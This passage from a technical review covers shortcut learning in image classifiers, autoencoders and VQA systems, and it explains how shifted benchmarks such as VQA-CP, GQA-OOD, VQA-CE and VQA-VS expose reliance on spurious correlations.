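Their artificial data has two classes and two numbers per example, a shortcut feature and a core feature. Each number follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other, so its sign predicts the label. Predictivity rises with $\mu$, from 80% at $\mu = 0.84$ to 90% at $\mu = 1.28$. To change availability, they multiplied each number by a factor $a$ before combining the two into a 100-dimensional input. This has the same effect as the factor of three for colour in the linear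 example. They could also make a feature harder to recover by passing it through a random nonlinear network, which is closer to the idea of complexity in simplicity bias.

Because the two features are correlated with each other, even the best possible classifier may make some use of the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured shortcut bias, which is

$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{network}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{best}}.$$

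Reliance is how closely a classifier's decisions follow the shortcut alone, minus how closely they follow the core feature alone. The bias can range from −1 to 1, and one illustrated network scored 0.53. With the core feature's predictivity fixed at 0.9, networks were biased towards a shortcut that was equally predictive but more available. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. In a test with a predictivity of 0.85 and an amplification ratio of 64, the bias grew with the number of layers.

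Linear models showed little bias. The features in Hermann and colleagues' data sometimes point to different labels, so a linear model with enough training can reach the best rule whatever the features' scales. This is consistent with the linear example, where colour's larger scale decided the final weights only because the correlation was perfect.

A nonlinear network can remain biased. Hermann and colleagues derive that an extremely wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a\mu$. A feature that is right 80% of the time would outweigh one that is right 90% of the time if its amplification were more than about 1.5 times as large. The derivation uses several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative of their measure, so the result gives the direction of the bias but little information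 about its size.

The effect also occurs in images. In one test, each image contained a circle and a square whose colours both helped to predict the label, with the circle's colour as the shortcut. When the circle was larger than the square, ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, relied too much on the circle's colour, even if the square's colour was more predictive. This supports the idea that colour can dominate shape partly because it covers an object's whole surface, although the experiment compared the colours of two objects, not colour with shape.

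Hermann and colleagues then varied the correlation between birds and backgrounds in the waterbird photographs, keeping the bird's predictivity at 99%. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where bird and background conflicted fell far more than it would for the best possible classifier. Accuracy on these images improved when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour. The strength of a correlation found in an audit therefore isn't enough to predict how much a network will rely on it.

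### Correlated attributes in networks that compress images

A network that has to reconstruct an image can't discard any of its attributes without making errors, whereas a classifier can discard those it doesn't need. Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then rebuild it from them. They trained 2,880 of these without labels, using six methods designed to give each attribute its own number. The images showed artificial objects, simple sprites and a robot arm.

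They correlated one pair of attributes at a time. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two attributes, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability of a combination is

$$p(c_1, c_2) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(c_1 - c_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

A smaller $\sigma$ means a stronger correlation. At $\sigma = 0.7$, a combination of the smallest size and the largest viewing angle is about a third as likely as one where the two match. At 0.4 it is about 4% as likely, and at 0.2 it is about 270,000 times less likely, so it effectively never appears.

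To measure mixing, Träuble and colleagues trained decision trees to predict each attribute from the network's numbers and recorded how much each number contributed. They used these contributions to calculate an entanglement score for each pair of attributes. The score is higher when the two attributes are harder to assign to separate numbers. The table gives the average score for each correlated pair and the typical score for the other pairs in the same networks.

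| Correlated pair | $\sigma = 0.2$ | $\sigma = 0.4$ | $\sigma = 0.7$ | No correlation | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| Sprite's orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

Entanglement increased with the correlation in all three datasets, but the effect was large only for size and viewing angle. Standard scores covering all the attributes at once did not reveal the increase. A network can therefore seem to separate attributes well overall while mixing the one pair that was correlated in training.

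Träuble and colleagues removed much of the mixing without retraining the networks. They used a small set of labelled examples to identify the two mixed numbers and fit a linear regression from these to the two attributes, then replaced the numbers with the regression's estimates. With 100 labels, the score for size and viewing angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at $\sigma = 0.2$, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at $\sigma = 0.4$. With 10,000 labels, the score at $\sigma = 0.2$ was still 0.15. The linear method failed for some attributes without a natural order, such as colour, where a small nonlinear network did better.

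Another remedy was to train on pairs of images that differed in a single attribute, without saying which. The training method estimated which numbers in the representation had stayed the same within a pair and forced them to match. This often separated the attributes perfectly by a standard measure, at every strength of correlation. The pairs preserved the correlation. When size changed, for example, its new value still came from the usual range for that viewing angle. But the remedy needs some independent variation. If every cube were grey and every cylinder cyan, no pair could change the shape without also changing the colour. In CoGenT, a grey cube and a grey sphere would make a suitable pair.

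The networks handled unfamiliar combinations despite the mixed numbers. Träuble and colleagues gave one network images of large objects at viewing angles where the training data had contained only small ones, and it reconstructed the images correctly. When they plotted the two numbers in which the network mixed size and angle against each other, the lines of equal size and equal angle formed a slanted grid, and the new combinations fell where an extension of the grid would put them.

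The slanted grid means that the representation was close to linearly factored, even though neither number encoded a single attribute on its own. A change in size moved the representation in roughly the same direction at any angle. This evidence comes from a detailed study of one network, so it shows that numbers that mix attributes can be harmless, but not that they usually are.

*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) replaced the requirement that the numbers in a representation be independent, which Träuble and colleagues had shown to conflict with correlated data. The new criterion requires only that any value of one number can occur with any value of another, however rarely. Training with it separated correlated attributes better than earlier methods did, in some cases by a relative margin of more than 60%. The criterion suits correlations that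 make a combination of attributes rare, but not those that eliminate it. CoGenT's Condition A contains no cyan cubes, for example, so a correct representation of that data would not meet the criterion.

### Coverage of combinations

Uselis and colleagues (2025) varied which combinations of attribute values appeared in training at all. They chose two attributes with $n$ values each and paired every value with only $k$ values of the other attribute, so training covered $nk$ of the $n^2$ combinations. With four colours, four shapes and $k = 2$, for example, each colour appears on two shapes and each shape in two colours. The networks had to name both attributes and were tested only on the missing combinations.

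Since every permitted combination is equally common, the mutual information between the attributes is

$$I = \log_2 n - \log_2 k = \log_2 \frac{n}{k}.$$

This is 2 bits when training covers a quarter of the combinations and 0.42 bits when it covers three quarters. In CoGenT's Condition A, it is 0.67 bits.

With $n = 3$ and $k = 2$, ResNet-50 scored close to 100% on familiar combinations but did much worse on new ones. Accuracy in recognising coloured digits fell by about 78%. In every dataset, accuracy fell little for at least one attribute, with these smaller drops ranging from 3% for sprite orientation to 17% for object hue. These figures are optimistic because Uselis and colleagues used the test data to choose the best version of each network, so as to give the networks the best chance of succeeding.

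Accuracy on new combinations improved when they increased $k$ with $n$ fixed, and also when they increased $n$ with $k$ fixed. The second result is more surprising because increasing $n$ strengthens the correlation by both measures. Going from four values to ten with $k = 2$ lowers the coverage from 50% to 20% and raises the mutual information from 1 bit to 2.3. Perhaps learning each combination separately is less useful to a network when there are many values to distinguish, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation. It does show that mutual information alone cannot rank datasets by the harm they will do.

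To examine the features, Uselis and colleagues trained probes on a balanced set containing every combination. They also calculated how well a sum of one vector per attribute value reproduced the network's activity $h(x)$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \lVert h(x) - u_{\text{colour}(x)} - u_{\text{shape}(x)} \rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert h(x) - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activity and the vectors $u$ include any constant needed. A value of 1 means that the representation is perfectly linearly factored. As coverage grew, the networks passed through three phases.

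| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of balanced probes | Structure of the representation | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 10% | Below 80% | Mixed | No better than chance |
| About 25–75% | About 100% | Partly linear | 60–80% |
| Above 75% | About 100% | $R^2$ above 0.8 | Above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle phase, a probe can recover both attributes almost perfectly, but the network still gets many new combinations wrong. CoGenT's Condition A contains 16 of the 24 combinations of colour and shape (67%), which falls within the range for this phase. The comparison is loose because CoGenT has several objects per scene and its attributes have different numbers of values, but it is consistent with the finding that PG+EE's fixed image features contained information that its later layers failed to use correctly.

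Linear structure helps because a readout can then work out a missing combination from familiar ones:

$$h(\text{cyan cube}) = h(\text{cyan cylinder}) + h(\text{grey cube}) - h(\text{grey cylinder}).$$

Uselis and colleagues prove that if a representation is perfectly factored and the vectors for different values are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to train a linear readout that recognises all the rest. One combination per value is not enough, because if cyan appears only on cylinders, no calculation can divide the activity for a cyan cylinder into a part for cyan and a part for cylinder.

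### CLIP and DINO

The networks in those experiments started from random weights, but current VQA models usually start with a pretrained vision encoder. Uselis and colleagues therefore tested several pretrained encoders, including CLIP, which learns from captioned images, and DINOv2, which learns from images without captions. They kept each encoder fixed, used two combinations per attribute value to estimate a vector for that value, and then used these vectors to classify new combinations.

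A perfectly factored encoder would have made no mistakes, but the encoders tested did very well on some attributes and poorly on others. In every dataset, the best encoder exceeded 90% on at least one attribute, and every encoder exceeded 90% in naming the background behind an animal. CLIP was strongest on colour, and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation. On photographs of real objects, every encoder recognised colour almost perfectly but did worse on shape.

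Results for trained probes were similar. On a set of irregular shapes, increasing the share of combinations in a nonlinear probe's training data from 25% to 93% raised its accuracy on new combinations from 70% to 95% for DINOv2, and from 64% to 84% for CLIP. Each encoder stayed the same, so the improvement must come from the probe. A readout trained on correlated data can learn the correlation even when the encoder never trained on that data.

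Pretraining helped, as all these encoders did better than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. But the large collection of web images that CLIP learned from also omits many combinations. Uselis and colleagues found that most pairings of common nouns and adjectives, such as "tiny seat", were rare or absent in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images.

### More images or more combinations

Uselis and colleagues tested whether training on more images of the same combinations would improve accuracy on new ones. They increased the training set fourfold, up to 30,000 images for two datasets and 120,000 for two others, but accuracy on new combinations remained 60–80% lower than on familiar ones.

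That test was harsher than it sounds because, with $n = 3$ and $k = 1$, every colour appeared on only one shape. The network therefore could not learn from the training images which attribute was which. A network that used colour for both answers would get every colour right and every shape wrong on the new combinations, however many images it had trained on. This result would hold for almost any learning method.

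Other tests don't have this problem. In photographs of real objects with $n = 3$ and $k = 2$, extra images again brought no benefit, even though the training data contained enough combinations to separate the attributes in principle. A vision transformer, the kind of network used in most current encoders, scored 66.0% on new combinations of irregular shapes and colours after training on 60,000 images, and 57.3% after training on 120,000. This is a single comparison, so the decline may be partly chance, but it gives no sign that more images of the same combinations help.

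Image generators show a similar pattern. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) compares training sets of equal size that have either many combinations with few images each or few combinations with many. Covering more combinations helped more than adding images per combination. In one test, generators trained on 75% of the combinations got both colour and shape right for every combination left out. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) also reports only limited gains from more data, but accuracy on new combinations dropped quickly when the training set became small. Quantity matters up to a point because a network needs enough images to learn each attribute.

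Adding only some of the missing combinations may create a new problem. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) describes CLIP models trained on chosen mixtures of objects and visual domains (kinds of image). Training on more domains helped, but the models could do worse on new objects in a partly covered domain than on a domain they had never encountered. One possible reason is that partial coverage creates a new correlation between the domain and the objects shown in it during training.

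In finished models, the effects of data quantity and variety are hard to separate because larger datasets usually contain more combinations. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compares 194 public models that link images with text. Model size correlated with overall performance (0.68) but barely with bias when several spurious attributes were present (0.05). The size and quality of the training data predicted accuracy on each model's worst group of images more consistently than model size did. This doesn't contradict the controlled experiments, which added only images of familiar combinations.

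Architecture can also help. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero and Barbiero (2025) trained more than 5,000 image networks and introduced a design that treats attributes more independently. The design used 16% more parameters than standard networks and improved accuracy by 23%. Keeping the attributes fully separate would have required 600% more parameters.

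### Varying the combinations in VQA

Kapl and colleagues applied the test to VQA using three kinds of computer-rendered scene. In CLEVRTex, the closest to CLEVR, objects vary in shape, size and material, giving 192 possible combinations. They set aside 20% of these combinations for testing and made easy, medium and hard training sets from the rest, each with about half as many combinations as the one before. Every set had 40,000 training images, with about 42 questions per image, so the amount of data stayed the same as the variety of objects fell.

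The table gives accuracy on questions about scenes made of new objects. The system used DINOv2's image features with a five-layer transformer as the readout.

| Scenes | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| Super-CLEVR | 68.1 | 63.0 | 51.7 |
| MOVi-C | 60.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 |

Accuracy on familiar objects, by contrast, rose as the variety fell. Anyone who tested only on familiar objects would have concluded that the least varied training set produced the best system. The drop on MOVi-C was small, perhaps because accuracy was already low on the easy version.

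All three versions started from the same DINOv2 features, so differences between them arose in the readout. Kapl and colleagues confirmed that the readout can fail on its own by replacing the image features with a list of the true attributes of every visible object. The readout then answered nearly every question about familiar objects, and nearly every question about new CLEVRTex objects after training on the easy set. But its accuracy on new objects fell markedly when it trained on fewer kinds of object, so it had learned combinations of attributes even though its input kept them perfectly separate.

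Kapl and colleagues also trained object-centric encoders, which compress DINOv2's 256 vectors per image into seven, each intended to represent one object or the background. With a small two-layer readout, this raised accuracy on the medium version of CLEVRTex from 58.8% to 71.1%. With the five-layer readout, accuracy rose by three points on the medium version and barely changed on the hard one, while the original features did better on the easy one. A convenient feature format can make up for a weak readout or limited data, but here it did not make up for the combinations missing from the training data.

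### Mixing, suppression and misreading compared

These studies found different faults partly because they trained their networks for different tasks. Hermann and Lampinen trained image classifiers to predict a single label, and colour alone was enough to predict it. The classifiers could discard shape without losing accuracy, so suppression was likely. Träuble and colleagues trained autoencoders to reproduce both attributes while keeping the latent variables independent, and mixing the attributes was the best way to do both.

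The measures also differed. Träuble and colleagues tested whether each attribute had its own number, whereas Hermann and Lampinen tested whether a probe could recover it from all the activity in a layer. The repair with 100 labels showed that a probe with access to both mixed numbers in an autoencoder could recover size and viewing angle, so these networks would show almost no problem by the second measure. The first measure would be of little use for an ordinary classifier, because nothing in its training encourages one number per attribute.

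Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, removed the difference in task. They trained networks to report colour, shape and texture at once, using images in which the three were unrelated, and measured how much of the variation in a layer's activity each attribute explained. Colour explained the most in plain convolutional networks. Shape explained the most in ResNets, which have extra connections that skip over layers, although these networks still learned colour fastest. With three objects in each image and a different set of questions, colour and texture explained more of the variation than shape did in both kinds of network.

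The architecture and the task can thus change which attribute dominates, even without a correlation in the data. A network may also use an attribute that accounts for only a small share of its activity. In the same study, simpler networks reported an easy and a hard feature with perfect accuracy, but the easy one accounted for far more of their activity. Someone who looked only at the largest patterns of activity could wrongly conclude that the hard feature was missing.

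Misreading appeared wherever experimenters held the features fixed and varied only the readout's training data, as in the probes on CLIP and DINOv2 and the VQA readouts of Kapl and colleagues. In the networks that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch, the fault changed as coverage increased. At very low coverage, even probes trained on balanced data did poorly, which suggests that the features were suppressed or badly mixed. At moderate coverage, the probes succeeded but the network's own readout failed. These networks all had the same architecture, task and measures, so the change in fault came from the data.

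Of the image classifiers, these are also the most similar to a VQA system, because they were trained on correlated attributes and had to report both. If VQA systems behave the same way, complete suppression of shape should be rare unless the training data has very few attribute combinations. With coverage like CoGenT's, the more likely fault is that the readout misjudges the shape of a cyan cube, even though a probe trained on balanced data could identify it as a cube.

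## Tests of answers on shifted data

If a network misclassifies the shape of cyan cubes, only a test that includes cyan cubes can detect the error. An ordinary test set has few or none, because it comes from the same source as the training data. Researchers therefore build shifted tests, in which correlations from the training data are rare, absent or reversed.

### Why an ordinary score hides the fault

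Let $p(x)$ be the probability of drawing item $x$, an image with a question, from the source of the training data, and let $y(x)$ be the right answer. The expected accuracy of a network $f$ on a test from that source is

$$\text{accuracy}(f) = \sum_x p(x)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x) = y(x)],$$

where the last factor is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An item that never occurs has $p(x) = 0$ and adds nothing to the sum. If two networks give the same answers for every combination in the training data, they therefore get the same score on any test drawn from it, whatever they answer elsewhere.

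In CoGenT's Condition A, for example, a network that recognised cubes by their outline would get the same score as one that followed the palette rule, however large the test set. But the second network would call every cyan cube a cylinder.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. These models can behave very differently when the data changes. Which one a developer gets may depend on details that the ordinary score doesn't measure, such as random starting weights.

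If conflicting items are rare rather than absent, the fault does lower the score, but only slightly. Suppose that a network identifies shape correctly on 90% of ordinary items and 22% of conflicting ones, as TbD-net did on the familiar and swapped combinations of CoGenT, and that 1% of the test items conflict. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.99 \times 90\% + 0.01 \times 22\% = 89.3\%,$$

which is 0.7 points lower than if it had scored 90% throughout. On a test of 10,000 questions, the standard error from sampling is 0.3 points. A fall of 0.7 points is just about detectable if someone knows that the score should have been 90%, but nobody does. A slightly worse choice of training settings could easily cost as much.

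The same 10,000 questions include 100 conflicting items. Accuracy on these items alone is 22%, with a standard error of about 4 points, so the gap of 68 points is far larger than sampling error. The overall average obscured this gap because so few of the items conflict. If only one item in a thousand conflicted, the overall score would fall by 0.07 points, and a designer would have to collect more conflicting items on purpose.

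### Right answers from wrong steps

Even a conflicting item can fail to reveal a fault, because a network can get a step wrong and still give the right answer. Johnson and colleagues looked for such shortcuts by removing steps from CLEVR's programs. They called the shortest version that still produced the same answer for the same image the "effective question".

One example question refers to a specific large blue cylinder in a scene with two blue cylinders. Every large object to the left of any cylinder in that scene is also a cylinder, so a network can choose the wrong cylinder and still answer correctly. The question is well formed, and a person would need all of it to identify the right object.

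Johnson and colleagues found that accuracy on questions about attributes was unrelated to the number of steps in the full program, but for every system they tested, it fell as the number of steps in the effective question grew. They also removed the questions that a network could answer from rough positions in the image, without relating one object to another. On the remaining questions about whether something exists, no system did better than always giving the most common answer.

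A network that mistakes every cyan cube for a cylinder will still count correctly when asked how many objects are cubes or cylinders. If it also mistakes cylinders for cubes, it will usually be right about whether two misidentified objects have the same shape, as the CoGenT scores showed. A question is therefore a good test for a fault only if the fault would change the network's answer. "What shape is the cyan object?" is a good test in this sense, but many longer questions about the same scene are not.

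### VQA-CP and its reversed answers

The first widely used shifted test for photographs broke the link between a question's opening words and its answer. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues built VQA-CP ("changing priors") by rearranging the existing VQA data. They grouped questions that had the same opening words and the same answer, such as all "What color is the" questions answered "white", and put each whole group into either the training set or the test set. They chose training groups that covered as many of the words in the test groups as possible. In version 2, about 99% of the content words in the test questions also occur in training.

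The stacked attention network scored 52.0% on VQA v2 but 25.0% when trained and tested on VQA-CP v2. The winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge fell from 59.7% to 36.3%, and a network that received only the question fell from 43.0% to 16.0%. A modular network was slightly behind stacked attention on VQA v2 but 2.5 points ahead on VQA-CP v2.

These drops in accuracy confirm that the networks had learned which answers go with which question openings. But the training data strongly supported those associations. If the "black" group is in the test set, for example, then "black" was never the agreed answer to a training question that began "What color is the". To answer the test questions correctly, the network has to ignore a pattern that had almost no exceptions in training, so nearly any method that learns from examples alone would show part of this drop.

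Many methods soon raised the scores on VQA-CP. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found that much of this progress came from exploiting how the dataset was built. Each group of questions goes either to the training set or to the test set, so answers that are common for a question opening in training tend to be rare in the test, and vice versa. A method can therefore score higher by avoiding the answer most common in training, whatever the image shows.

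To demonstrate this, they wrote a program that ignores the image and uses only the question's opening words. It counts how often each answer occurs with each opening in the training data, then draws an answer at random with a probability inversely proportional to its count. The program scored 83% on yes-or-no questions and 49% on number questions, more than any published method they compared. A standard trained network scored 43% and 12%. The program scored almost zero on all other questions, which have too many possible answers for this method to work.

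In another demonstration, they blocked a trained network from giving its highest-scoring answer, without training it any further. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 43% to 82% on the VQA-CP test, but fell from 79% to 44% on questions held out from the training data.

Two common practices hid the fact that a method can score well on VQA-CP by reversing the answers common in training. VQA-CP has no validation split, so most researchers chose their settings on the test set, which favours settings that reverse the answers. They also checked ordinary performance by retraining on VQA v2, where reversal has less effect because the answers are more balanced. Teney and colleagues tried a simple penalty that lowers a network's confidence in the correct answer when the question is paired with a random image. With the setting that did best on the test set, the network scored 55.4% on VQA-CP, higher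 than the published methods in their comparison. The penalty lowered accuracy on questions held out from the training set from 64.7% to 54.2%, but lowered it by less than three points when the network was retrained on VQA v2.

A weaker penalty raised accuracy by about two points on the questions that are hard to guess, and lowered it by about as much on held-out training questions of the same kind. Teney and colleagues take this as a sign of some real improvement. They recommend testing the same trained network on both kinds of data and reporting the hard-to-guess questions separately.

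### Grounding that worked with random cues

Another group, visual grounding methods, encourages a network during training to rely on the image regions that people considered relevant to the question. These methods did well on VQA-CP, and the natural explanation was that the networks had begun to use the image properly.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether better grounding explained the gains from human cues. They replaced the cues with random, irrelevant ones and found similar improvements. They conclude that the gains came from regularisation rather than better grounding, because the extra training objective makes it harder for a network to overfit the usual answers. A simpler penalty without any human annotations came close to the best results of the time.

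Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that the image features given to a VQA system often lack the relevant information. For instance, if an object detector has missed a banana, training the network to attend to the banana's region cannot help. They found that grounding methods can be much more effective when the evaluation corrects for this. Their finding is compatible with the random-cue experiment, since grounding may help when the features are good enough even if it did not produce the earlier gains. That experiment still shows that a method can improve scores on shifted data for a reason unrelated to its design.

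### Rare answers and counterexamples

Three later benchmarks avoid the artificial reversal by leaving the natural regularities in the training data and selecting unusual items for the test. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, made the first, GQA-OOD, from the GQA dataset. They group questions by subject, such as the colour of roses, and calculate how evenly each group's answers are spread:

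$$\bar e = -\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answer $i$ and $d$ is the number of different answers. The result is 1 if all answers are equally common. They keep the groups below 0.9 and call an answer rare if its count is at most 1.2 times the group's average.

In an invented group of 100 questions about roses, the answer is "red" for 70, "pink" for 20 and "yellow" for 10. The spread is 0.73, so the group is kept. The average count per answer is 33, which puts the limit for rare answers at 40. "Pink" and "yellow" are therefore rare, and "red" is common.

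To check the benchmark, Kervadec and colleagues trained one copy of a network on GQA's balanced training set and others each on a tenth of its raw, unbalanced data, which is ten times as large as the balanced set. Overall accuracy was only 0.9 points higher with balanced data (60.7% against 59.8%), but accuracy on the rarest answers was 6.3 points higher (24.6% against 18.3%).

LXMERT, a network pretrained on about nine million question-image pairs, had the highest accuracy of the networks tested, at 57.7% on common answers and 49.8% on rare ones. When the right answer was rare, it gave a common one about 25% of the time, and 42% of the time under the strictest definition of "rare". A similar but smaller network that received a list of the true objects instead of an image did almost equally well on common and rare answers.

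Much of the difficulty with rare answers therefore seems to come from imperfect vision. When the image features are unclear, the usual answer is often the best guess, just as colour can help to guess the shape of a partly hidden object. However, the VQA readouts of Kapl and colleagues failed on new objects even with perfect input. This may be because the combinations in that experiment did not occur in training, whereas rare answers in GQA-OOD can.

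In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) looked for regularities that involve the image as well as the question. Like Manjunatha and colleagues, they mined rules, but they used the human answers in VQA v2's training set and labels from an object detector, so the rules don't depend on any VQA system. One rule gives the answer "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It is right for 98% of the training questions it matches. It fails for a question about the sports field in the background, where the answer is "soccer".

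VQA-CE is a test based on about 1.12 million rules for predicting answers, roughly 90% of which combine words with objects. It consists of 63,298 counterexamples, the validation questions for which every matching rule gives a wrong answer. For another 147,681 questions, at least one rule is right. VilBERT, a pretrained network, scored 80.5% on these easier questions and 39.2% on the counterexamples. The test also compared UpDown, which detects objects and applies attention to them, with BLOCK, which combines image and question in a more complex way. BLOCK scored 0.4 points higher overall but a point lower on the counterexamples, so the system with the better overall score probably relied more on the rules.

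Dancette and colleagues also looked for rules that particular systems might be following. One rule predicts "skateboarding" when a question about a sport accompanies an image of a skateboard. It applies to 31 validation questions and is wrong for four of them. UpDown and VilBERT gave the rule's answer all 31 times, including those four. A single rule has too few counterexamples to prove much, but the wrong answers are better evidence that the systems follow it than the correct ones, which could come from recognising what is in the image.

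The most detailed of these benchmarks is VQA-VS, which Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, built from VQA v2. It has one ordinary test set and nine shifted ones, each for a different kind of cue. Four use only the question (its opening words, a keyword, two keywords, or the opening with a keyword), two use only objects in the image, and three combine question and image. To choose the keyword for a question, they calculate for each word $w$ and the answer $a$

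$$\log \frac{p(w,a)}{p(w)\,p(a)},$$

which is the logarithm inside the formula for mutual information, and take the word with the highest value. For "What color is the banana?" the keyword is "banana". They then group questions by cue and select rare answers in the same way as GQA-OOD.

The table compares the scores of UpDown, also called UpDn or BUTD, on all four benchmarks. The VQA-CP scores come from Si and colleagues, who trained separate copies of the model for the two columns. The VQA-VS score is an average over the nine shifted sets.

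| Benchmark | Shifted items | Ordinary score (%) | Shifted score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v2 | Openings paired with answers that they did not have in training | 65.3 | 41.6 |
| GQA-OOD | Rare answers for the subject of the question | 51.6 | 42.1 |
| VQA-CE | Questions for which every matching rule is wrong | 63.5 | 33.9 |
| VQA-VS | Rare answers for one of nine kinds of cue | 65.2 | 46.8 |

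The drop in a system's accuracy on shifted data only indirectly measures how much it relied on a correlation, because unusual items can be harder for other reasons, such as small objects or few training examples of the right answer. "Yes" and "no" are also less common answers among the counterexamples in VQA-CE, so a guess is less likely to be right. Comparing two systems on the same items avoids some of these problems.

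Si and colleagues also varied the share of typical questions in the training data while keeping its size fixed. Accuracy on typical questions levelled off once they made up about 30% of the data. As their share rose further, accuracy on the rare answers fell substantially.

### Methods that did not carry over

The later benchmarks let researchers check whether the methods developed for VQA-CP had solved the general problem. One of the best-known methods, Learned-Mixin, gives a network the usual answers for each type of question during training, so that the network has less need to learn them, and withholds them during testing. LMH, a version with an extra penalty, raised UpDown's score on VQA-CP v2 from 41.6% to 52.0%. But it raised the score by only 0.35 points on VQA-CE's counterexamples, and it lowered the average on VQA-VS by about one point. The version without the penalty lowered accuracy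 on GQA-OOD's rare answers from 42.1% to 32.2%.

Dancette and colleagues compared other methods. Most had gained between 5 and 20 points on VQA-CP, but the largest gain on counterexamples was half a point. Kervadec and colleagues tested three methods on GQA-OOD, and accuracy fell on both common and rare answers.

The way researchers chose their settings explains some of this. A method called SSL raised UpDown's score on VQA-CP by 16 points. On VQA-VS, it raised the score by 0.2 points when Si and colleagues selected the best version using the shifted test data, but lowered it by 1.2 points when they used ordinary validation data. Using ordinary validation data is the realistic procedure, because in practice nobody knows in advance how the data will shift.

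Pretraining helped more. The pretrained model LXMERT scored 53.7% on VQA-VS, seven points higher than UpDown, but it still did far worse there than on the ordinary test. These systems are all several years old, so their scores do not indicate how well today's models would do.

### Current models and unusual scenes

Multimodal language models learn from too much data for benchmark designers to rearrange, and the designers usually can't count what was rare in it. Tests for these models instead show objects and scenes that contradict common experience. *VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses altered versions of familiar objects, such as a drone with eight propellers instead of the usual four.

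The tests separate two reasons why a model might give a wrong answer about an image of an unusual drone. The text of the prompt may mislead it, or it may rely on what it already knows about drones. In each test, the image supports one answer, a false statement in the prompt supports a second, and general knowledge supports a third. For the drone, these could be eight, six and four. Before these tests, the model must answer correctly when image, text and knowledge all agree, and give the usual answer when it has only a question about typical drones.

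Across 11 open models, errors from general knowledge were more common than errors from the misleading text. The best model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, answered from the image in 79.7% of the tests, from general knowledge in 18.2% and from the text in 2.1%. The smallest, Qwen3-VL with two billion parameters, answered from the image in only 17.9%. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL made fewer errors of both kinds than the smallest model, with errors from the text falling from 39.6% to 6.5% and errors from general knowledge from 42.5% to 29.6%.

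The benchmark's design may exaggerate how much models rely on general knowledge. Lu and colleagues swapped the positions of the image's answer and the text's answer between two rounds, but they always listed the answer from general knowledge as option A. Option A was also the right answer in both preliminary checks, so a model that prefers the first option would pass them easily and then appear to rely on its knowledge. The checks also don't establish that a model can count eight propellers when nothing misleads it. With only 300 samples, the benchmark gives a rough estimate of the balance between the two kinds of error.

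In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, ViSiP-Bench, with 4,500 questions about scenes that are rare but possible, such as a square watermelon. They avoid impossible scenes because a model might fail on those for reasons other than its expectations. They also argue that accuracy alone understates how much models rely on their expectations. The expectations of the six models they compared agreed less than 80% of the time, although benchmark designers usually assume that all models share the same ones. One small model expected dolphins to be pink, so a picture of a pink dolphin would not conflict with its expectation. More than 15% of the items in earlier benchmarks could be answered correctly without the image, so they can raise accuracy without testing whether the image overrides an expectation.

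Their remedy is to find out what each model expects. They ask the question first without the image, which gives an answer $a_B$, and then with it, which gives $a_V$. If $a^*$ is the right answer for the image, the prior adherence rate is

$$\text{PAR} = \frac{\text{number of items with } a_B \neq a^* \text{ and } a_V = a_B}{\text{number of items with } a_B \neq a^*}.$$

Accuracy and the adherence rate are both calculated only on items that the model got wrong without the image. In an invented example, a model gets 15 of 100 items right without the image and keeps those answers when it receives the image. Of the other 85, it now gets 45 right, repeats its earlier wrong answer on 34 and gives a different wrong answer on 6. Ordinary accuracy is 60%, but on those 85 items accuracy is 53% and the adherence rate, the share of answers repeated, is 40%.

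GPT-5.5 had the lowest adherence rate of the 24 models, at 26.0%, with an accuracy of 69.9%. These figures imply that 87% of its errors were the same answer it had given without the image. This share exceeds 80% for every model. If a model misjudged the image and chose evenly among the three wrong options, only about a third of its errors would match its answer without the image. The models' errors therefore closely follow their expectations, although a model might also fall back on an expectation because it could not make out the image.

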